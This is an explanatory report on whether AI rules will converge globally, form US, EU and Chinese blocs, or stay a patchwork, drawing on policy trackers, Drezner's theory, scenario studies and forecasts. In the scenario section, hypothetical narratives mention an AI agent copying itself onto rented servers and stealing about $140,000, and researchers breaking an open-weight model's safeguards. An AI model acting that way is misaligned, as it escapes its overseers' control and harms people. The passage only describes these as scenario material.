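# Will AI rules converge or split into blocs? Forecasts, drivers and consequences

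## Three possible futures for AI rules, and where the rules stand in December 2026

AI regulation consists of the laws, regulations and official guidance that governments use to control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union, the United States, China and dozens of other jurisdictions each write their own, and a company that offers one AI model everywhere has to deal with all of them. Analysts disagree about whether governments will settle on a common minimum, split into American, European and Chinese camps, or keep different national rules without forming camps.

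Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository that tracks changes in digital policy, monitors more than 60 jurisdictions daily, and its monthly reviews cover AI and three other areas. For October 2026 alone, Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list a European consultation on how to enforce the EU's AI law, an Italian decree naming the authorities that will apply that law there, a joint statement on AI safety by the EU and Canada, and a new Japanese council on AI and digital reform. The decree matters most to whether rules converge, since a consultation or a joint statement binds nobody.

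### The European, American and Chinese approaches

The EU has one general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. It was the first comprehensive AI law anywhere, and it sorts AI systems by risk and bans the uses that lawmakers judged unacceptable, such as manipulation (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). In August 2026 the Act's transparency rules took effect, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The EU has delayed some of the Act's other duties. By late November the Commission was questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

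The United States has no national AI law. Some states have passed their own, though Colorado later cut its law back, and the White House wants light national standards, according to Chee. This could change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI. But the new Congress does not sit until January, and President Trump can veto what it passes.

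China regulates AI piece by piece. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees several separate regulations. According to Chee, these mainly concern the legality of data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the protection of minors. China released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). In October the government consulted on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls, which limit selling technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it.

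### How to tell which outcome has occurred

A *shared baseline* is a minimum set of AI rules that the main powers, including the United States and China, all apply. A single rule can be enough. For example, the world would have a shared baseline if American, Chinese and European law all required developers to test whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) helps people make biological weapons before they release it, and officials in all three places checked that developers did so. The three could still have different rules on facial recognition or copyright. They wouldn't need a treaty, because governments can adopt the same rule through separate laws. But a deal between Washington and Brussels that left out Beijing would not qualify.

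*Bloc fragmentation* is a split in which groups of countries follow incompatible American, EU or Chinese rules. Two sets of rules are incompatible if a developer cannot obey both with the same product or conduct. For example, one government might demand access to a model's inner workings while another forbids the developer to give it. The term applies only if other countries have also taken sides. A fair test for blocs is whether an observer who knows only which power a country follows can guess most of that country's AI rules.

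In a *patchwork*, national rules differ without forming blocs, so knowing one of a country's rules doesn't let you guess the rest. A country might take its risk categories from the EU, its labelling rules from China and its leniency towards start-ups from the United States. Companies have to spend money on lawyers and paperwork, but they can usually comply everywhere, either by adjusting the product to each market or by meeting the strictest rule in all of them.

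Much of the writing on the subject uses the word "fragmentation", which can mean either blocs or a patchwork. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, for example, argues that the debate shifted in 2025 from an ideal of coherence across borders towards the reality of regulatory fragmentation, which is compatible with either outcome. Ifri (2025), the French Institute of International Relations, is more definite and describes a "balkanization" among three AI "blocs". But three approaches form three blocs only if others follow them.

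By the tests above, the legal duties of December 2026 look most like a patchwork. *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023), last updated in October 2026, finds no standard approach to AI regulation, but it does find common patterns, such as governments tending to begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy and legislating later, if at all. Chee describes Singapore as still relying on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. Digital Policy Alert (2024), after comparing eleven AI rulebooks, warned that a patchwork could become entrenched and split the world market into isolated regional blocs. The state of the rules in 2026 cannot show whether the patchwork will last or give way to blocs.

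### What exactly converges

Convergence of AI rules can mean several things. Governments may state the same principles, such as that AI should be safe and fair. They may impose the same legal duties, so that a developer must do the same things in each country. Or they may enforce those duties in similar ways, with comparable inspections and penalties. Agreement is rarer and harder to reach on duties than on principles, and rarer and harder still on enforcement.

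The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It found that 126 of the governments show a commitment to responsible AI, but binding rules are less common. Where a country had an active framework covering one of the policy areas under review, the framework was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and only 22% in the Global South. The index found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of those in the Global South. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the first and second editions of the index.

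The index is based on human rights, and much of what it covers (worker protection, AI literacy, governments' disclosure of their own systems) has little to do with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Its evidence also ends before the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. Still, 126 governments have a commitment, but implementation follows in only about half of cases, and closing a gap that large would take a lot of new enforcement since September 2025. Adams and colleagues conclude that AI governance is fragmenting before countries have established any shared minimum level of protection.

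Common duties do not guarantee common enforcement, even inside the EU, where one Act binds every member state. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act. He argues that the single market now depends less on what national rules contain than on how national authorities enforce them. If 27 countries with a common court can enforce the same law differently, a baseline among the United States, China and the EU would be at least as exposed to uneven enforcement.

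Governments can also adopt similar duties when their principles differ. The EU and China hold very different views about who should control information, but the EU's transparency rules require labels on deepfakes, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. A company that labels its synthetic video for one market has therefore done much of the work for the other. The United States has no such national duty. On this point, the EU and China are closer to each other than either is to the United States, which doesn't fit the expectation of a Western bloc opposed to a Chinese one.

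The subject of the rules matters as much as the level. Most AI law deals with everyday uses such as hiring, lending, policing, advertising and chatbots for children. A much smaller part deals with the extreme risks of frontier models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Rules in these two areas need not converge or split together. Rules on everyday uses touch speech, privacy, labour and religion, where countries have long disagreed and will continue to, but few governments want a stranger to have an AI model that can design a pathogen.

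In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a group of governments in trying to address AI's extreme risks separately from other issues. They called for stronger controls on frontier AI, with mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counts more than 30 mostly European countries as signatories, while Buza and Yönt Gökcen count 20 governments and the EU. The difference may only reflect late signatures or different ways of counting EU members. The signatories agree in principle about extreme risks, but the call does not create any duties.

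Three levels and two subjects give six places where the world's rules can converge or diverge, and a forecast of "convergence" is hard to score unless the forecaster specifies which one. The United States and China could accept binding rules on bioweapons testing, the matter their talks bear on most, and keep opposite rules on everything an ordinary user would notice. They could also sign the same statements about fairness every year without sharing any duties.

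### Agreement in principle only: the New Delhi declaration

Something close to this second possibility happened in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in an annual series previously held in Britain, South Korea and France. The summit ended with a declaration that 86 countries had signed by the time the organisers released it, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The version in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 states, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The United States, China, Russia and Iran are all on the list.

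The text is short and has little substance, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "recognize" and "take note of" voluntary initiatives, whereas parties to a treaty would undertake to act. These initiatives are a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a platform for sharing safety tools, and principles on retraining workers. On security, the signatories support "industry-led voluntary measures" and agree that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The text places no duty on developers, sets no thresholds or deadlines, and gives nobody the job of checking.

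The American signature shows how little the text demanded. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. In New Delhi, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the United States signed the declaration the next day. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that such wide support showed the industry approved of the agenda, Khaleej Times reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" because governments could build binding law on them.

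Russell may turn out to be right, but so far the declaration is poor evidence for or against a shared baseline. A government that signs a promise with no content learns nothing about whether its rivals would keep a demanding one, and nobody at the summit proposed a demanding promise and saw it refused.

### Drezner's typology

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offered an explanation of why some international rules are effective and others are not in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), well before governments had any significant AI rules. He defines great powers as jurisdictions whose markets are too large for companies to abandon, and in 2007 he counted two, the United States and the EU. In *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, he writes that a concert of the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. In his view, effective rules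 follow when these powers agree, and no number of summits or campaigns can substitute for that agreement.

Whether they agree depends on how much each would gain from a common rule and lose by switching to it. Suppose the United States and the EU would each gain 3 from having one common rule instead of two, and a side that gives up its own rule loses *c* from rewriting laws and disrupting industries. If both adopt the American rule, the United States gains 3 and the EU gains 3 − *c*. If *c* is 1, both come out ahead under either rule and disagree only about which to adopt. If *c* is 5, each does better keeping its own rule than adopting the other's, and no deal benefits both unless they find a compromise under which each loses less than 3. Drezner calls the set of deals that would leave every great power better off the "bargaining core", and without such a compromise it is empty. He gives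 the example of electrical sockets. Travellers would like a single design, but no country will rewire itself to get one.

The second question is what other countries think. In this theory, they cannot stop the great powers, but their views determine what form the result takes. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four kinds of standard.

| | Great powers and other countries agree | Great powers and other countries disagree |
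|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree with each other** | *Harmonised standards*: everyone adopts the same rules. Drezner's case: technical coordination of the internet. **Outcome for AI: shared baseline** | *Club standards*: the great powers set the rules among themselves and press the rest to comply. His case: rules against money laundering. **Outcome for AI: shared baseline, with reluctant followers** |
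| **Great powers disagree with each other** | *Rival standards*: each great power has allies who share its view. His case: genetically modified food. **Outcome for AI: bloc fragmentation** | *Sham standards*: agreements on paper that nobody enforces, over rules that stay national. His case: online content. **Outcome for AI: patchwork** |

The column headings fit the bottom row loosely, because other countries can't agree with all the great powers when those powers disagree with each other. In that row, the columns show whether other countries cluster behind one power or another, which is also the difference between blocs and a patchwork. Drezner's cells don't match the three outcomes perfectly elsewhere either. A patchwork can exist without any global agreement, even a sham one. The New Delhi declaration belongs in the sham cell, but a signatory would find it hard to violate, and Drezner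 had in mind agreements that governments sign and then break.

China is the larger complication. An agreement between the United States and the EU counted as a full concert in 2007, but today it would produce at most a Western bloc. In a later chapter on the regulation of online platforms, Drezner added China to his great powers and wrote that any truly global economic governance now requires its consent. A third power makes agreement harder because three powers, instead of two, must accept the domestic costs of a deal. Bach (2007) had already drawn this conclusion from *All Politics Is Global* in a review of the book. Drezner expected sham governance of online content to last another generation.

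That forecast should not be extended to all of AI. Drezner expects coordination to be hardest where the affected industries are old and cannot move, because the people in them cannot leave and so fight change through politics. Rules for everyday AI uses affect many such interests, including employers, banks, police forces and broadcasters. Rules for frontier models affect a few young companies and, so far, little settled law. On this reasoning *c* should be low for extreme risks and high for everyday uses, and the same three powers could end up in the top row of the table on one subject and in the bottom row on the other. The weak point is that Drezner counts only losses to domestic industries. If Washington and Beijing regard frontier models as instruments of power over each other, a common rule could bring them losses that his model does not include.

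Critics have also attacked the idea that governments decide everything. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007) that the model works perhaps 75 to 80% of the time and fails for the internet itself. European governments opposed TCP/IP, the protocol the internet runs on, and the American government only partly backed it. The table would predict rival standards, but the world got a single one because engineers in universities and companies built something better and everyone else joined them. Later, when the United States and Europe disagreed about who should oversee internet addresses, Europe did not set up a competing system because the single network was too valuable to break up.

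AI resembles the internet in that private companies build the technology and know far more about it than their regulators do. So developers might settle on common testing methods before governments do, and legislators might then write those methods into law. But a developer who adopts a strict safety test gets no benefit like the one engineers got from adopting TCP/IP, which connected them to everyone else who used it. The developer may also fall some months behind a competitor who skips the test.

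## Scenario studies of AI governance in 2030

A scenario study describes several futures in detail, usually without estimating how likely each one is. Governments use these studies to check whether a policy would still work if the world turned out differently than they expect. Several recent ones cover AI in about 2030 and give some idea of what a shared baseline or a split into blocs might look like. Their methods make them poor evidence about which outcome will happen.

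### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British government, developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI but hard to predict. They are how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate. The team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

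Many of the 32 combinations are inconsistent. The team removed these using morphological analysis, which tests every outcome against every other and discards combinations in which two conflict. For example, if analysts decide that very unsafe AI and very wide use cannot coexist, they remove eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can each go either way. After the full analysis, 13 combinations remained. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

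Half of the original 32 scenarios must have been at the cooperative extreme, but none of the final ones was. On a scale from 1 to 5 for global cooperation, two scored 1, two scored 2, and "AI Disappoints", in which the technology improves slowly, scored 3. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future because the scenarios include no new British policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought that containing the risks and securing the benefits would take policy intervention. The lack of close cooperation in the 2023 set is therefore at least partly due to how GO-Science selected the scenarios.

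GO-Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), separates the effect of AI on jobs from the use of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. Even two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but four of the five scenarios are clearly based on ones from 2023. The exception, "Augmented Growth", is the only scenario with high cooperation, and GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

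### Rules and standards in the five British scenarios

At the bottom of the 2026 cooperation scale, rivalry over powerful military AI leads to international fragmentation and conflict and disrupts AI supply chains. At the top, countries still compete and build military AI, but they agree on shared standards for governing it, and supply chains are fairly stable. The scale covers only the range GO-Science considers plausible by 2030, so the top score of 5 does not mean full cooperation.

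A single score therefore covers common rules, armed conflict and trade, which can change independently. For example, two governments can avoid a war and keep selling each other chips without sharing any AI rules. The table gives the score in each narrative's heading, the narrative's content on rules and spheres of influence, and the closest of the outcomes defined earlier. The matches are judgements, since GO-Science did not use those categories.

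| Scenario | Cooperation (1–5) | Rules, standards and spheres of influence | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Governments increasingly restrict trade in the inputs to AI, and China may be closing in on the United States. The narrative mentions no shared rules. | Unclear, but compatible with a patchwork |
| Open Frontier | 2 | The world largely splits into American-led and Chinese-led spheres. Chinese systems set de facto standards in most regions, and Western rules have little hold over them. | Two blocs |
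| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards for the most capable systems. They include the EU and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). Compliance with wider international baselines is only partial. | Western baseline, with a weak global one |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two American companies supply most users. Some countries' access to the best systems depends on their geopolitical alignment, which can limit their choice of policy. | Dependence on the United States, perhaps leading to blocs |
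| Take-Off | 1 | "AI alliance" blocs multiply in an arms race. Washington controls access to the leading systems and lets the Five Eyes in before the public. | Blocs |

The score doesn't reliably show whether countries share rules. Slow Burn gets a 3 although its narrative has no common rules, apparently because good cyber defences stop attacks between states from escalating. In Open Frontier and Take-Off, countries group around a technology supplier or a military ally, but these groups may not be regulatory blocs, because the narratives don't establish that their laws are incompatible. A country could run Chinese models and still write its AI law in the European style. A later section considers whether rules follow technology.

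None of the five GO-Science narratives clearly puts the United States and China under common rules. Augmented Growth comes closest, with shared safety standards that cover the United States and the EU, and international "red lines" that keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. But GO-Science does not name China as a party to anything, and it describes growing suspicion that certain nations are subverting the measures. Even on a generous reading, in which China has accepted the wider baselines but does not fully keep to them, the result would be a working agreement among Western allies and something close to one of Drezner's sham standards for everyone else.

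GO-Science includes a more complete agreement among the shocks against which it advises officials to test their plans. It describes three kinds of shock, one of which is an event that nobody expects, and its example of such an event is the whole world coming to support the same safety standards for the industry.

### Other studies, other variables

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, set out four scenarios with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. In the ideal scenario, global governance achieves both aims, so AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone. In two others it achieves one at the expense of the other, and in the worst it achieves neither.

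These axes measure how good the world's rules are, but they are little help in judging whether the rules are the same everywhere. A high safety score could come from a single treaty or from three strict sets of rules that contradict each other. The OECD treats "the global governance system" as having one set of priorities, which leaves out much of the disagreement between the US, the EU and China.

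The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treated agreement between the powers as a separate variable. It listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. Such a framework would be close to a shared baseline for extreme risks, though the minimum of 20 members makes it harder to reach. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

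*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios with two endings each. In at least three of the ten endings, the United States and China adopt a common rule on advanced models.

The first is "Decentralised Mayhem". A research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and a wave of automated hacking follows. In 2028 the American, European and Chinese governments hastily pass harmonised laws against openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). There is no treaty, and an international AI summit at about the same time attracts mostly Western countries, but the ban would still count as a shared baseline if all three governments enforced it. The scenario is now less plausible because it depends on AI progress levelling off in late 2026, which did not happen.

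The other two endings belong to the story "Diplomacy". In 2029 the American and Chinese leaders agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, and to ban open-weight models above 10²⁷ FLOP. They do not restrict development inside the companies, because neither can be sure that the other would stop. In "Unstable Pause", the deal stays between the two countries. Safety researchers elsewhere cannot study the newest models, progress on controlling AI lags, and in 2031 both governments begin to make exceptions for scientific projects. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers find reliable ways to detect deception by AI systems, and the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies then need a licence, which requires standard safety techniques, audits and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The countries sign only after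 2030, so even this optimistic ending has no global licensing regime by the date the British scenarios describe.

In one ending, "Silicon Blackmail", the EU weakens proposed limits on the use of training data after three American companies hint that they might leave the European market. Another, "Multipolar World", ends with American, Chinese and European blocs after a nuclear standoff over Taiwan. Outside auditors work in the main data centres and chip factories to check that nobody breaks a truce on military AI, which suggests that blocs could, at least in theory, share a limit on the most dangerous uses.

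Cooperation in these stories tends to follow a disaster or a near miss. Before the 2029 deal, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. Incidents also come before cooperation in GO-Science's Augmented Growth. A companion analysis, Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, concludes that meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents, mainly because rivals distrust each other and cannot verify what happens inside a data centre. These are reasonable grounds for the conclusion, but the stories add little support. Diplomacy lists "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among its starting assumptions, so its story could hardly have turned out otherwise.

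Canadian officials worked on a different problem, the threat of advanced AI to national security. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the government's Privy Council Office brought about 30 people together for a day in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the exercise, which used three variables: how fast AI improves (five options), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). The paper covers five of the 30 possible combinations. In the mildest, AI barely improves after 2026. In the next, it approaches human ability in most fields and could jump ahead at any moment. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, controlled by several rivals, by one actor or by nobody.

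The study lists geopolitics among the variables it mostly leaves out. It recommends international cooperation, including between the United States and China, as probably necessary to avoid the worst risks. The closest it comes to a shared baseline is a variant in which governments jointly ban AI above a certain level. The study expects such a ban to be hard to maintain, but safer than a natural pause in progress that might end without warning. It explains why governments might want common rules but does not predict whether they would agree to any.

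### Why the number of scenarios is not a forecast

GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its study, so the fact that only one of the five British scenarios scores above 3 for cooperation does not mean that cooperation has about a one-in-five chance. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving estimates of likelihood and decided against it.

Whether a scenario appears in these studies is a poor guide to how likely it is. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but they included a scenario with it because some companies and governments are counting on it.

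Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota both advised the Centre for Future Generations, and their own report cites its scenarios. The Centre used the earlier British exercise to support its choice of method. Two of the people it thanks, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised on or reviewed the British update. If this fairly small group shares a blind spot, it will appear in several studies.

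GO-Science comes close to forecasting in its key findings, where it expects global competition to continue and spheres of influence to emerge under American and Chinese leadership. It adds that these findings describe patterns across its scenarios and are not predictions. However, a pattern across five scenarios chosen for their variety may result from how they were chosen. The expectation could well be right, but support for it has to come from the evidence GO-Science collected separately on export controls, national investment and military rivalry, not from the scenarios.

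### Futures that the method leaves out

Scenarios built by combining variables can cover only the variables chosen for them. None of GO-Science's six uncertainties is about whether EU rules spread to other countries, and EU rules do not become the world's standard in any of its five narratives. The spread of EU rules is one of the main ways analysts expect AI law to converge. Its absence from the British scenarios is not evidence against it, because GO-Science did not design them to examine it.

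The British set also has no scenario that combines very capable AI with close cooperation. Take-Off, its scenario with the most capable AI, has a cooperation score of 1. According to GO-Science's evidence annex, highly capable systems could either drive an arms race or mobilise countries to cooperate. The British scenarios cover only the first possibility, so a reader who knew only them might think that rapid progress rules out cooperation. Diplomacy, in the Centre for Future Generations' set, covers the second.

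GO-Science left out anything the British government might do, so that officials could add a policy and see what changed, but it admitted in the 2023 study that it is implausible for Britain to do nothing until 2030. The omission would hardly affect most countries' prospects, but it excludes the route to a baseline in Diplomacy, where Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates the early international work on safety, Britain helps to organise a summit on AI security, and a global institute later opens in London. GO-Science did not apply the rule completely, since in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes, which include Britain, agree on standards.

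Scenario studies probably underrepresent a lasting patchwork of national laws more than any other future, even though it is the one that the rules of December 2026 most resemble. National laws that differ in dull ways for another decade make a poor story and a weak test of a government's plans. GO-Science wants its scenarios to be "stretching", and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its own as thought-provoking starting points, chosen for more than their plausibility. Of the five British scenarios, only Slow Burn fits a patchwork comfortably, and it barely covers law. People who read many scenario studies are therefore likely to overestimate the chance of a dramatic outcome, whether a treaty or an arms race.

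Role-playing games have some of the same limits. One lesson Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) drew from *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the future of AI, was that unexpected crises can dramatically change the course of events. A game has the advantage that players can do things its designers did not foresee, but the designers still decide who takes part and which actions are allowed.

### The authors' defence

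The likely defence of these studies is that much of this criticism is fair but misses their purpose. The scenarios are meant for stress-testing, in which officials take a proposed policy and ask how it would perform in each future. GO-Science also argues that some uncertainty is too deep to resolve by calculation, so a probability would give false comfort.

Suppose Britain considers a law that makes every frontier developer pass the EU's safety tests before selling a model to British customers. In Augmented Growth, the law adds little burden because the allies already share standards. In Open Frontier, it has little effect on the leading Chinese models, which anyone can download. In Take-Off, an American public-private partnership controls the best systems and Britain gets limited access months later, so it cannot set conditions. Officials could conclude, without knowing how likely any of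 the three futures is, that the law needs a plan for open-weight models and an early deal with Washington on access.

British departments use the scenarios to test their strategies. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reinterpreted "global cooperation" as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much the country influences international standards.

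GO-Science also recommends "backcasting", which means choosing a desired future and working backwards to the steps that would bring it about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done something similar in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The plan shows what such a deal might involve. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a goal in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

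The defence is good for stress-testing, but it is weaker when the set of scenarios omits a future that matters. A policy that would fail in a lasting patchwork, or under rules that the US and China both enforce, can pass all five British tests. Many policies also do well in one future and badly in another. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between preparing its companies for American and Chinese blocs and paying inspectors to help enforce a common baseline. To choose sensibly, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is, which the scenarios deliberately leave out.

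## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

A few forecasting platforms and surveys give numerical estimates of how AI rules will develop. Most of the forecasts are about an agreement between the United States and China, which forecasters consider unlikely before 2030. In the largest recent survey of foreign policy experts, most respondents expected little common governance by 2035. Very few of the questions can distinguish a split into blocs from a patchwork of differing rules.

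### The chance of a US-China treaty

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a probability for a future event and be scored once the outcome is known. It has two long-running questions on a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the United States and China will both have signed one before 2030, 2035 or 2040. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about whether both will be party to one, meaning legally bound by it.

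| Date of forecast | Question | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Party to a treaty | 20% | 30% |
| January 2025 | Signed a treaty | 35% | 59% |
| July 2025 | Party to a treaty | 19% | 30% |
| August–October 2025 | Signed a treaty | 26% | 40% |
| August–October 2025 | Party to a treaty | 16% | 25% |

Forecasts of a signature fell during 2025, with the chance of one by 2040 dropping from 71% to 50%. But only 19 people had answered that question in January, and 26 had by the time of the later figures in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, seven pessimistic newcomers could have caused much of the fall even if nobody changed their mind. The question about being party to a treaty had 22 forecasters.

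These figures predate the New Delhi summit and the US-China talks of 2026. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This group is much larger, but its question has an earlier deadline. If the chance of a treaty is the same every year, 26% by 2030 corresponds to about 16% for the period from June 2026 to the end of 2028. The remaining difference between 16% and 9% might come from the wording, since a limit on development is harder to agree on than monitoring, or from a more pessimistic view of US-China relations. The 9% forecast is not evidence that the diplomacy of 2026 had made forecasters optimistic.

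A small play-money market on Manifold, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, stood at 23% in March 2026 for an enforced halt by the end of 2033. At the yearly rate implied by Metaculus' 9%, a US-China limit of any kind would have about a 24% chance by then. It is odd that these chances are so close, since a halt is much stricter than a limit. Both forecasts could be right if a halt that left out one of the two countries counted, or if the chance of an agreement rose steeply after 2028. More likely, the handful of traders on Manifold disagree with the forecasters on Metaculus.

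### From signing a treaty to being bound by it

The two older Metaculus questions together imply a forecast that neither contains. If a country has to sign a treaty before it can be party to it, then

P(both party by 2030, given both signed by 2030) = P(both party by 2030) ÷ P(both signed by 2030).

Dividing the 19% probability of being party (July 2025) by the 35% probability of signing (January 2025) gives about 54%. A treaty that both countries signed by 2030 would therefore have a slightly better than even chance of binding both by then.

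That number is unreliable, partly because the two forecasts are six months apart and the forecast for signing fell substantially in 2025. Using the August–October figures for both raises the answer to 62% (0.16 ÷ 0.26). The groups of forecasters were also small. If each of those later figures could easily be five points off, the result could be anywhere between 35% (0.11 ÷ 0.31) and 100% (0.21 ÷ 0.21). Different people may also have answered the two questions, in which case the ratio doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. The starting assumption is also not quite true, because a country can join many treaties later without having signed them.

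History suggests that even 54% is too high. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither had ratified it 25 years later. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty, and the Senate would have only months to approve one signed in 2029. The president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but forecasters would then have to settle whether it counts as a treaty.

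### National restrictions and serious accidents

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions asked from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

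Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Few people would have predicted such an intervention a year earlier, but it did not count under the survey question because Anthropic had already released the models.

The 50% suggests that forecasters find national restrictions much more plausible than a treaty. It is not a forecast of convergence, because one government acting alone would be enough for a "yes" and China is not on the list. A shared baseline does not require a treaty, so low odds for a treaty may understate the odds of a baseline.

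The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups thought such an event, if it occurred, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies probabilities of about 31% and 35% by that year. The estimate does not cover whether governments would respond with common rules.

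### Experts expect little common governance

The most direct evidence on fragmentation comes from a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that respondents placed AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fragmented, where each major country has its own competing framework, to fully coherent (100), where all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms. More than 80% chose the fragmented half. The median answer was 29 and the mean was 32.

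A score of 29 is a position on a scale, not a 29% chance of common rules. Two people who chose it could expect very different outcomes, such as three hostile blocs or a hundred slightly different laws. Because the scale has no separate position for blocs, the survey is evidence against a strong shared baseline but doesn't favour either alternative.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel guessed what share of the panel would later say that AI progress most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average guess was 23%, but the institute's report presented this result as a probability. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

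The council recruited respondents mainly from its own members. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84% were in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or over. Far more rated themselves as familiar with international relations (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%). The results therefore mostly show what the American foreign policy establishment expects, and their counterparts in China, India and the EU might well expect something else.

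Respondents thought an agreement between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route to a binding multilateral one, and that the EU was also important. Just over half thought a US-China conflict would fragment governance further. More than 70% thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition, and a similar share expected the same of a serious AI accident. The council's shorter summary, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, restates this last result as more than 70% seeing an accident as the *most likely* trigger for change. The full results do not support that, because someone can believe that an accident would bring rules together and still expect a trade deal to do it first.

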